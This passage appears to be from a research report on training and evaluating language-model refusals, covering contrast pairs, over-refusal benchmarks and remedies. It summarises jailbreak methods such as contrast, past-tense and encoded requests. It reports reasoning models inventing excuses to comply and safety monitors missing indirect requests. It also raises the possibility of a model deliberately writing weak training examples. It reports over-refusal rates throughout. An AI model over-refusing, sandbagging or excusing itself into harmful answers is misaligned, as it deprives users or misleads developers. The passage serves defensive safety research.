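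That same rule could cause errors on negated requests, because the judge might pass a list of warnings that contains every method the plain request asked for. To apply the invariance standard, the judge would have to compare the methods themselves.

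## Contrast pairs and bad examples as training data

A contrast pair is two nearly identical inputs whose one difference should change the correct response. In refusal training, the model should answer one request in the pair and refuse the other. Developers use these pairs because a model can learn a shortcut from ordinary examples. If every harmful request in the training data contains the word "kill" and no harmless request does, the model can get every training example right just by checking for that word.

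### Small edits that expose a shortcut

An ordinary test may not reveal the shortcut, because test data often has the same gaps as training data. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give an example from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. In both the training set and the test set, the word "cat" almost never appears in pairs where the second sentence follows. A model can therefore score well partly by treating "cat" as a sign that the second sentence doesn't follow.

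Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits to existing test items that change the right answer. The versions of an item form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. A model that refuses everything is right on half the requests in a collection of safe and unsafe pairs, but it gets no complete pair right. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. Failing a contrast set shows that a model draws the line in the wrong place near those items. Passing is weaker evidence that the line is in the right place, because nobody can write every possible edit.

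In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used similar edits for training. They paid people to turn negative movie reviews into positive ones, and vice versa, while changing as little as possible. The table gives results for a small neural network that classified reviews as positive or negative.

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
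|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the network trained on the original reviews had relied heavily on cues that the rewriters did not change, such as the film's genre. Once the training data included both versions of each review, each genre appeared equally often with good and bad opinions, so it was no longer a useful cue. The larger model BERT did better on the rewritten reviews, but its accuracy fell by more than 30 points on sentence pairs like those in SNLI in which one sentence had been rewritten.

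### Safe and unsafe versions of a request

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used contrast pairs to test refusals in *XSTest*. They wrote 250 safe questions containing alarming words, then made small edits to produce 200 unsafe ones. For example, a question about killing a Python process might become one about killing a person. Llama 2 70B, with its original safety instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed violence in a safe context, such as a video game. Mistral 7B refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also answered even the most unsafe ones, a failure that testing with safe questions alone would have missed. Röttger and colleagues attributed the mistaken refusals to "lexical overfitting", or too much sensitivity to particular words.

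CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that models should not simply comply with, includes contrast examples for training as well as testing. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) explains that training on refusals alone can make a model reject questions such as "How to break into the car detailing business?" In experiments on Tulu 2 7B, preference training on the contrast examples led to less over-refusal than any tested method of training on example answers.

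Models released since then rarely fail these tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran several public test sets on six commercial models in August 2026. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the safe questions in XSTest and at most 1.3% of CoCoNot's harmless requests. But they refused 15% to 45% of FalseReject, a newer set of requests also labelled harmless. The models have evidently learned the distinctions in the older tests but not how to recognize harmless requests in general.

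Models do respond to more than a request's subject. Jordan took 265 requests that a model had sometimes refused, all for usable material such as instructions or code, and had them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four attempts. This is like refusing to give steps for killing a houseplant but explaining why houseplants die. Jordan did not test paraphrases that kept the original aim, so some of the change could come from the rewording itself.

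### Harmless words that trigger refusals

A harmful request usually has harmless parts. "Can you help me write a plan for killing a houseplant?" includes an ordinary appeal for help and an ordinary task, and a model trained to refuse the whole request may learn to associate those parts with refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by having GPT-4o remove the harm from training requests and keep everything else. A version of Llama 3 without refusal training refused 3.6% of the cleaned requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. It still refused 71% when harmless requests paired with answers made up 80% of the weight in training.

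Xue and colleagues then used the cleaned requests to write examples with answers, so that the same harmless wording would appear in training with both refusals and answers. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca.

| Test | Before refusal training | Trained with general examples | Trained with matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
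| Harmless JBB-Behaviors requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| School math problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

Training on the matched examples gave far better results on harmless requests and slightly worse safety, though the model still refused many more harmless requests than it had before. The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because a model trained on 22,000 ordinary answers should not refuse nearly every math problem. Those refusals suggest that something was wrong with the balance of that training.

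A second experiment, using reinforcement learning, avoids this problem because neither version refused any math problems. Matched examples still cut refusals of the harmless JBB-Behaviors requests from 67% to 18%, but they raised the model's answer rate on SORRY-Bench from 8% to 25%. Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so all these figures are approximate.

How closely the examples match also matters. With looser rewrites of the cleaned requests, the model refused 60% of everyday requests, up from 21%, and answered 4% of harmful ones, down from 8%. The model learns little about where the line between harmful and harmless requests is when the two examples are very different.

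*Safety for Whom?* reports a better trade-off from pairs of political requests that share a topic and differ in intent. Adding these pairs to the training data cut refusals of the harmless requests in new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. Average accuracy across the two halves therefore rose from

(91.9% + 67.1%) / 2 ≈ 79% to (87.7% + 95.8%) / 2 ≈ 92%

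The training sets differed in other ways too, so the pairs may not deserve all the credit.

What a model learns from the harmless examples can also affect its refusals. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a set of examples for reducing over-refusal in which 65% of the answers close with a hope that they help. A model trained on a mixture that included this set ended 20% of its safe responses to jailbreaks the same way, while models trained on safety examples alone never did. A habit of answering anything worded as a precaution might also carry over and, unlike a polite closing line, could be harmful.

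### Pairs that change the subject and pairs that change the logic

Whether contrast pairs would help with negated requests depends on what the pairs change. A developer who wants a model to withhold ways of killing a houseplant could train it on any of these pairs:

| What changes | Request to refuse | Request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How do I kill a houseplant? | How do I kill a weed? |
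| Negation, without "kill" | Which treatments does a houseplant not survive? | Which treatments does a houseplant survive? |
| Negation, with "kill" | Which treatments kill a houseplant? | Which treatments do not kill a houseplant? |

Each pair is consistent with some rules and inconsistent with others.

| Rule the model might learn | Subject pair | Negation pair without "kill" | Negation pair with "kill" |
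|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if "kill" appears | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Refuse if "kill" and "houseplant" both appear | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Refuse if "houseplant" appears with "kill" or "not" | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Refuse if the answer would reveal how to kill a houseplant | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The subject pair teaches the model not to refuse just because a request contains "kill", but it doesn't teach the model to take "not" into account. Adding only the first negation pair could teach it to treat "not" as another sign of a harmful request. Both negation pairs are needed to prevent this, because "not" appears in the harmful request in one and in the harmless request in the other.

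Most existing safety pairs resemble the subject pair. XSTest varies the meaning of a word, the target of an act or its setting, but none of its ten types varies negation. Some of its questions contain a negation, such as one asking why black beans should never be president. That question is safe because it is about beans, so making it unsafe requires changing the subject, while the "never" can stay.

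Newer collections often keep the form of the request fixed on purpose. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses matched requests that change the reason for refusing but keep the structure as similar as possible. This is good experimental practice if the subject is what matters, but the pairs then contain no information about structure.

*The Safety Operator* (2026) describes 200 matched pairs that share key nouns. Its design rules exclude harmless requests with explicitly protective wording, such as asking how to prevent something, because models recognize them as safe and refuse about 0% of them. This makes sense in a test of over-refusal, where a question that no model gets wrong is uninformative. However, protective wording also makes a negated request look safe, and training on pairs like these would give a model no examples of that wording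 in a request it should refuse.

Contrast pairs can cover logical form. One of the edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected changed "The man has no glasses" to "The man wears glasses", and Gardner and colleagues changed the order of two events by replacing "once" with "before". HateCheck includes negation pairs for hate speech. Refusal data seems not to include such pairs, although the experiment that retrained a model on varied grammar shows that the forms in safety data can make a large difference.

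More subject pairs might make the problem worse. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) reports that when several features determine the right answer but the edits change only some of them, training on the edited pairs can keep a model from learning the others. If thousands of pairs show that the noun decides whether to refuse, a model may learn to rely on the noun and give less weight to "not". Nobody appears to have tested this for refusals.

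### Where the bad examples come from

Training data also has to include bad answers, both for preference training and to show safety classifiers what to block. A developer who wants a classifier to catch ruinous houseplant plans needs examples of them, and the obvious way to get them is to ask a language model. This is a counterexample request made in good faith. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, acknowledges the difficulty with the example of a security company that wants phishing emails to train its classifiers, a request that scammers could also make.

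Models with refusal training decline some of this work, even when the purpose is to remove harmful content. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) used language models to rewrite toxic text as non-toxic text, and the researchers had to train a separate classifier to filter out the refusals. Little published evidence shows how often models decline such requests, and the rate probably depends heavily on the stated purpose, as it did when Kanke asked models for fallacious arguments.

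Developers can avoid the shortage by using an older model, an internal version without refusal training, or harmful text that people have already written. An older model may instead produce too few refusals. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, researchers used models such as Mistral 7B, which complied with so many harmful requests that the researchers had Gemma 2 27B write 5,200 additional refusals and redirections. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses a model to turn existing harmful text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses and explains why.

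Filtering can remove the most useful training examples. In *Safety for Whom?*, the researchers instructed a model to refuse harmful requests and kept only the responses that a second model accepted as refusals. The first attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 requests, or 19.9% of the total, and these may have been the hardest cases. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79. A developer who discards the failures could lose a disproportionate number of negated requests if the model tends to answer them.

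A model that is unwilling to write a bad example could also deliberately write a weak one. Under the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behavior, Claude may object openly to a task, as a conscientious objector, but should not sabotage it or secretly withhold effort. A developer who sees a refusal can look for another source of training data, but a weak example is harder to notice. If every "ruinous" plan in the data tells the owner to put the plant in an oven, the classifier may miss a plausible plan that slowly drowns the roots.

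### Training on bad reasoning

Models that reason before answering can also learn from examples of bad reasoning. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu, 2026) uses conversations in which the written reasoning leads to the wrong decision, either answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The method places these conversations in the model's context before a new request and trains the model to respond correctly to that request.

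For training on example answers, let *C* be the bad conversations, *x* the new request and *y* a sound piece of reasoning with the right answer. Training increases

log *p*(*y* | *C*, *x*)

The model therefore learns to reach the right decision despite having just read the bad reasoning in *C*, and is never trained to produce that reasoning. The method also works with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same request. The three researchers report that the method made models safer and more helpful without reducing their performance on tasks such as mathematics.

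Including both kinds of mistake is important because each of the four starting models tended to make one or the other. Two gave unsafe answers to at most 1% of plain harmful requests but refused 50% and 16% of harmless ones. The other two refused 1% and 3% of the harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 41% and 50% of the harmful ones. For a negated request, a similar pair of bad examples could include reasoning that approves a dangerous list because it consists of warnings, and reasoning that rejects ordinary care advice because it mentions damage. Training on written reasons for good decisions is a related method with its own drawbacks.

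### Describing a boundary or showing it

A developer who wants examples near the refusal boundary can either describe the boundary to a model or show the model requests from both sides of it. Jordan compared these approaches while preparing a persuasion study that needed questions Claude Opus 5 would sometimes refuse. All the questions asked for a negative opinion about real institutions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. A question was usable if Opus 5 refused it at least once in four attempts.

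| How the questions were written | Written | Usable | Share usable | In the final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a written specification | 100 | 10 | 10% | 6 |
| From lists of refused and answered questions | 40 | 28 | 70% | 21 |
| By editing one refused question | 40 | 28 | 70% | 4 |
| By Opus 5, predicting its own refusals | 40 | 9 | 22.5% | 6 |
| From lists, with forced variety | 180 | 41 | 22.8% | 23 |

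GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all the questions except those from Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely wrote a question that Opus 5 would refuse when it was given only a specification. It did so seven times as often when it was given lists of questions that Opus 5 had refused and questions that Opus 5 had answered, and had to infer the difference.

Editing a single refused question, with no answered questions for comparison, worked just as well as writing from the lists, which weakens the case for teaching by contrast. Staying close to a known refusal may be enough. The lists did seem to add variety, however. After Jordan removed near-duplicates, 21 of the 28 usable questions written from the lists remained, compared with four of the 28 edited ones. The writer with the lists had apparently found new usable questions, while the edits mostly produced variations on old ones. These counts could also depend on which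 of two similar questions Jordan kept.

The advantage shrank when Jordan required each new question to combine a different type of institution with an assigned criticism. Only 22.8% of these questions were usable, and the rate for individual criticisms ranged from none in ten to six in ten. Examples from both sides of the boundary seem to have helped locate it for similar questions, but much less for others.

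These results are only suggestive for refusal training, because GPT-5.6 Sol used the lists to write questions and was not trained on them, and most of Opus 5's refusals in this study expressed doubt about the facts rather than concern about harm. The results do fit the evidence from contrast pairs that a model learns the distinctions in its training data and extends them unevenly to new cases. Pairs about houseplants and negation might not teach a model to handle negation in requests about other subjects, so a developer would need to vary the subject and the logical form together.

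Opus 5 predicted its own refusals poorly, so asking a model which negated requests it would refuse is no substitute for sending it those requests and recording what it does.

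## Remedies and what they cost

Developers can use contrast pairs to try to teach a model a better rule for refusing. They can also have the model reason about a request before answering, check an answer before sending it, or leave some harmful knowledge out of training. Researchers have tested a few of these remedies on contrast requests and past-tense questions, but apparently none on negated requests.

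### Instructions to think first

Sachdeva and colleagues proposed two defenses against contrast requests. Both are instructions added to the prompt, so they need no retraining. The first tells the model to break the request into parts and identify its intent, then refuse if the intent is malicious and avoid writing the contrasting material. The second tells the model to consider what the likely answers would enable someone to do, and to refuse if that is harmful, however the request is phrased.

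On the same five models and three test sets, the average attack success rate fell from 57%, with up to two attempts, to 4% with the first defense and 3% with the second. A general instruction to be safe lowered the rate only to 34%, and paraphrasing each request before it reached the model lowered it only to 43%. Paraphrasing probably did little because a paraphrase of "a care plan and its opposite" still asks for the opposite.

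The first defense mentions contrasting material, so it was partly designed for this attack. But both defenses also stopped all the other jailbreaks the researchers tried on Llama 3.1 8B, and they cut the average success rate of those jailbreaks on Gemma 2 9B from about 14% to 2%.

The main results include no harmless requests, so they don't show whether the models became too cautious. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction to analyze intent before answering. They measured how often models refused harmful SORRY-Bench requests that had been reworded in several ways, and harmless OR-Bench requests, which models often refuse by mistake.

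| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, told to analyze intent | 43% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to analyze intent | 61% | 83% |

In both models, refusals of harmless requests rose by more percentage points than refusals of harmful ones. On XSTest, which is easier, over-refusal rose by only 4 to 6 points. The instructions that Sachdeva and colleagues used might have increased over-refusal less, but that would need to be tested.

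The two defenses would probably differ more on negated requests than they did on contrast requests. Someone who asks what never to do to a houseplant appears to have a good aim and usually does, so a model that checks for malicious intent will rarely find it. Checking what the answer would enable comes closer to the invariance standard, because the warnings enable the same acts whoever asked for them. But almost any safety warning enables something harmful, so the model would still have to weigh the warning's value against the harm.

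### Training a model to reason about safety

Developers can also build the reasoning into training. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o harmful requests and had it write out its reasoning, following a set of guidelines, before refusing. Other models checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the requests, reasoning and refusals without the guidelines, much as OpenAI had removed its written policy when training o1.

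They compared this model with one trained on plain refusals of the same requests. Each model gave one answer to each test request.

| Test | Attack success, plain refusals | Attack success, safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% |
| Past-tense questions | 50% | 17% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% |

Neither model had trained on these past-tense questions, so the drop from 50% to 17% is useful evidence that reasoning helps refusals carry over to a new grammatical form. In a separate test of over-refusal, a model trained with the method scored 92% on XSTest, slightly lower than the 95% for Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. This comparison doesn't show whether the method causes more over-refusal than training on plain refusals.

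Wang and colleagues argue that the plainly trained model already had the knowledge it needed but failed to use it. When they sampled 64 answers to each past-tense question and counted the attack as a failure if any answer was safe, attack success fell from 50% to 20%. This is a very lenient test. If a model refuses a request only 5% of the time, and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one refusal in 64 is

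1 − 0.95<sup>64</sup> ≈ 96%

The result shows that the model could refuse most of these questions, but an occasional refusal is weak evidence that it understood why it should refuse.

Guidelines can also be added after training. In another test, many successful attacks used invented roles, so the researchers put a guideline about roles before each request. The attack success rate fell from 68% to 14% for the model trained to reason but stayed at 96% for the model that wasn't. A guideline about what an answer would reveal might also help with negated requests, though the researchers wrote theirs after seeing which attacks worked.

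### Reasoning that excuses a harmful answer

More reasoning does not always make a model safer. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models that developers had trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 plain requests in the StrongREJECT test set. Afterwards, they gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95%. The threshold for harm was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it was the same before and after training.

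In 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, the written reasoning contained an excuse that the user had not given. For example, a model asked how to kill a houseplant might write that this is wrong, then suppose that the user is a botanist testing how hardy the plant is. The models identified the harm in more than 85% of these cases. When asked only to classify the requests, they correctly labeled 95% to 99% as unsafe.

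Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses affected the answer by taking 102 cases from one model and regenerating each excusing sentence until it no longer made an excuse. The original sentences had weakened the model's internal harm signal and strengthened a signal associated with compliance, while the replacements changed neither signal much. Strengthening the harm signal after an excuse also produced more refusals. This is good evidence that the excuses affected the answer and didn't just follow from a decision already made.

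Adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to about 1,000 examples of technical reasoning brought refusals above 95% without reducing scores on science and mathematics. About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained one of the excuses, but the model refused anyway. Yong and Bach's main tests left out harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the fix's effect on over-refusal is unclear.

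A negated request could make this problem worse because its wording already suggests a harmless purpose, such as protecting a plant, so the model doesn't have to infer one.

### Checking the answer instead of the request

A check on the answer should depend less on logical form. Frost appears in the answer whether the user asked what kills a houseplant or what to avoid, so a check that looks for damaging treatments has the same thing to find. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, trained models to use this advantage. For each request, the model:

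1. writes a hidden summary, one to five sentences long, of the answer it would give
2. compares the summary with a safety policy
3. writes the full answer if the summary is safe, or a refusal if it is not

The training set has about 80,000 examples. A further version uses reinforcement learning, which rewards safe summaries as well as safe final answers.

The table compares both versions with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that filters the answers of an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. Attack success is the average over plain harmful requests and seven kinds of jailbreak, some of which revise a request repeatedly. A different classifier judged the results.

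| Method | Attack success rate | Safe XSTest questions refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.7% | 6.4% | 61.9% |
| Separate filter | 12.9% | 6.4% | 61.6% |
| Draft and check | 4.2% | 2.8% | 59.8% |
| Draft and check, with reinforcement learning | 0.4% | 0.8% | 57.6% |

The clearest drawback is the drop in general ability, measured as an average of three tests. The comparison with the filter also favors the trained models somewhat, because they were trained on examples from three of the seven jailbreak methods. But they also beat the filter on one of the other four, which adapts to the model it attacks.

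Checking also takes time. With the check, Qwen 2.5 7B took 77 seconds instead of 58 on a set of mathematics problems. It took less time on harmful requests, because a refusal is shorter than a long harmful answer. Cao and colleagues also trained a version that skips the check on ordinary questions, and it took 62 seconds on the mathematics problems. That version could be a poor choice for negated requests, because they look like ordinary questions.

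A separate filter usually blocks the whole answer, but a model that checks its own draft can replace it with a different answer. Cao and colleagues used this approach for requests about self-harm, training the model to respond supportively instead of only refusing. The same approach would suit contrast requests, which have a safe half that the model could answer.

The form of a request can still affect a check on its answer in several ways. A checker may accept harmful detail because the answer presents it as a warning, as some safety judges appear to do. If the checker also reads the request, a protective purpose could mislead it as it misleads the model. A short summary may also omit the detail that makes an answer dangerous. "Common mistakes in houseplant care" sounds harmless even if the full answer gives the temperature and time needed to kill the plant. Rewarding the model for safe-sounding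 summaries could make this worse, although Cao and colleagues' low attack success rates suggest that it was not a common problem on their tests.

### Filters that share the model's blind spot

Filters that read only the request cannot check the content of the model's answer. For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) had a model rewrite 647 harmful requests at three levels of directness without changing their aim. Gemma 4 31B complied at least once in eight attempts with 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the least direct. The filters also missed more of the indirect requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the least direct.

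For 344 requests, the model refused the bluntest version but answered a softer one. The four text filters missed between 153 and 321 of these requests. A second layer of protection adds little if it fails on the same requests as the first. Combining filters barely helped when they had to share a 1% limit on false alarms, and all seven monitors together missed 184 requests, more than the best monitor alone.

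Karne then retrained the filter Qwen3Guard on several sets of examples. The table shows how many indirect harmful requests the filter caught, counting only those the model would answer, and how many harmless ones it flagged.

| Training examples | Harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests flagged | XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests at every level of directness | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
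| Harmful and harmless requests at every level | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The filter learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm because only the harmful examples used it. Adding harmless examples in the same style mostly corrected this. The last version also included a penalty for changing the filter's scores on harmless text, so its improvement can't be attributed to the extra examples alone.

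The type of harmless example also mattered. Karne also trained a filter on the harmful requests in their original wording and 1,350 harmless requests from OR-Bench. Adding the OR-Bench requests reduced the share of indirect harmful requests it caught from 42% to 4%, apparently because the filter learned to treat indirect wording near a sensitive subject as a sign that a request is safe. Training a model on thousands of innocent questions about what to avoid, with no harmful ones in the same form, could similarly teach it to treat negation as a sign of safety.

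### Consistency across wordings

Training can also reward a model directly for treating different wordings alike. Wu and colleagues put 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests into the same seven kinds of disguise and grouped the versions of each request together. They trained models to state the underlying request before responding. One of their methods also gives each version a score *s*, which is positive if the model leans toward refusing and negative if it leans toward answering. For a group of harmful requests with average score *s̄*, training reduces

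variance of *s* + γ × max(0, *m* − *s̄*)

where γ is a weight and *m* is a target. Suppose three versions of a request about killing a houseplant score 4, 3 and −1. The average is 2, but the model still leans toward answering the third. The variance is (4 + 1 + 9) / 3 ≈ 4.7, so training pulls the scores together. The second term is needed because scores of −2, −2 and −2 have no variance either, and a model with those scores would consistently answer all three. For harmless requests, the second term pushes the average the other way.

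On Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised refusals of reworded harmful requests from 22% to 47% and cut refusals of harmless OR-Bench requests from 26% to 17%, but refusals of safe XSTest questions rose from 11% to 16%. On Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmless requests rose on OR-Bench and fell slightly on XSTest. A developer who used only one of these tests could reach the wrong conclusion about either model.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, used two copies of the same model. The first copy, the student, answers a disguised request. The second, the teacher, stays fixed and sees the plain request, which it would refuse. For each token *y* in the student's answer, training reduces

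log *p*<sub>student</sub>(*y* | disguised request) − log *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*y* | plain request)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.006, their log probabilities differ by log 100 ≈ 4.6, so training makes that token much less likely. Because the student generates new answers throughout training, the training corrects its current mistakes instead of teaching it to copy a fixed set of refusals.

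Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others, using an attacking model trained separately against each of the three models. Attacks succeeded about 97% of the time on the original models and about 1% of the time after training. The models kept more of their general ability than when they were trained on fixed refusals, but some still lost part of it.

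Neither method can treat a negated request as a disguised version of the same request, because adding "not" can change whether the model should refuse. Developers would have to group requests by what the answer would reveal.

Copying the teacher's refusal would also be too strict for safety questions. If the teacher refuses to explain how to kill a houseplant, and the student must also refuse when asked what never to do to one, the owner gets no warnings. In another experiment, Han and colleagues gave the teacher a relevant safety fact, and the student learned to mention such facts without seeing them in the prompt. A developer could similarly tell the teacher to give general warnings without dangerous detail. However, the extra caution might spread to harmless questions. One of the three models in that experiment afterward scored 0.81 instead of 0.89 on harmless questions from the same subjects.

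### Teaching reasons

Most refusal training examples contain a stock phrase followed by an explanation. Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two in *Refuse without Refusal*. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the responses to the harmful ones. In the houseplant case, one version might say "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and explain that killing the plant would hurt its owner, while another would give only the explanation.

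| Response in training, Llama 3.1 8B | Safe XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered, two test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| Stock phrase, then reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason, then stock phrase at the end | 60% | 2% and 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% and 5% |

Dropping the stock phrase greatly reduced over-refusal and slightly raised the number of harmful answers on one test set. On four harder sets, including jailbreaks, the average rate of harmful answers was 20% with reasons alone and 21% with reasons and the stock phrase. Kim and Kim argue that a model can easily associate a stock phrase with alarming words, whereas a reason has to fit the particular request. The version that names the act supports this explanation. For a negated request, the equivalent would be a reason that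 refers to the answer, such as "these warnings would tell someone how to kill the plant", but nobody seems to have tried it.

The models were weak to begin with, and even the best version did not fully answer a fifth of the safe questions. There is some evidence from more capable models that reasons learned in training can carry over to very different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but did not improve behavior in separate audits.

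That contrast favors explanations over narrow practice, but Anthropic's interpretability team still considers generalization a problem. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. Neither source deals with negated requests. Together they suggest that developers should expect explanations to transfer better than narrow practice, but should test whether they do.

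### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model can't reveal it, whatever the logical form of the request. This protection would also remain if someone removed the refusal training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the Chinese developer removed cyberattack material from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far more capable at hacking, even without the material.

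A model can presumably use its general knowledge of programming to work out much of what was removed, and the same knowledge helps people defend their systems. Removing knowledge should work better for isolated facts that a model can't easily derive. It would work very badly for houseplants, since anyone who knows that a fern needs water can infer that withholding water will kill it.

### What the missing figures hide

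The table lists the main results for remedies that act on the model or its answers. The safety tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Test | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to identify intent | Contrast requests, five models | 57% to 4% | Not in the main results |
| Instruction to consider consequences | Contrast requests, five models | 57% to 3% | Not in the main results |
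| Training to reason about safety | Past-tense questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 50% to 17% | 8% on XSTest, against 5% for a different model |
| Separate output filter | Mixed attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 35% to 13% | No change on XSTest |
| Draft and check, with reinforcement learning | Mixed attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 35% to 0.4% | 6% to 1% on XSTest |
| Consistency within groups | Reworded requests, Qwen 2.5 7B | 78% to 53% | 26% to 17% on OR-Bench, 11% to 16% on XSTest |
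| Consistency with a teacher | Trained attacker, three models | 97% to 1% | No overall figure |
| Reasons without stock phrases | Plain requests, Llama 3.1 8B | 2% to 6% on one set, 2% on another | 61% to 29% on XSTest |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show how misleading a safety result can be when the last column is empty. They argue that every test of disguised harmful requests needs a benign arm, meaning harmless requests in the same disguise. They then compare the two refusal rates:

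harm gap = (harmful requests refused) − (harmless requests refused)

In one experiment, four small models received 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on matching themes, first as plain text and then in an encoded form. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the requests were encoded, it refused 99% of both. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 91% of the encoded harmful requests and 30% of the encoded harmless ones. Llama would look safer than Qwen in a test that used only harmful encoded requests, even though its refusals of encoded requests didn't depend on whether they were harmful.

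Testing only harmful requests can also hide progress. Zhang and colleagues followed another model through three stages of post-training. Its refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be chance. But its harm gap rose from 20 points to 46 because it had begun to answer more of the harmless requests.

They also sent plain text with the instructions that had accompanied the encoded requests. In two of the four models, those instructions caused most of the reduction in the gap, and in a third model the encoding did. The size of the effect also depends on the encoding, since a second encoding left Llama with a gap of 18 points.

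Even the figures in the last column of the table come mostly from harmless requests in ordinary forms, so they would not reveal a model that refused every request containing "never". If killing houseplants were the forbidden subject, the harmless test requests should include questions such as "what should I never do to a leather chair?" and requests for general plant warnings that the developer wants the model to answer.
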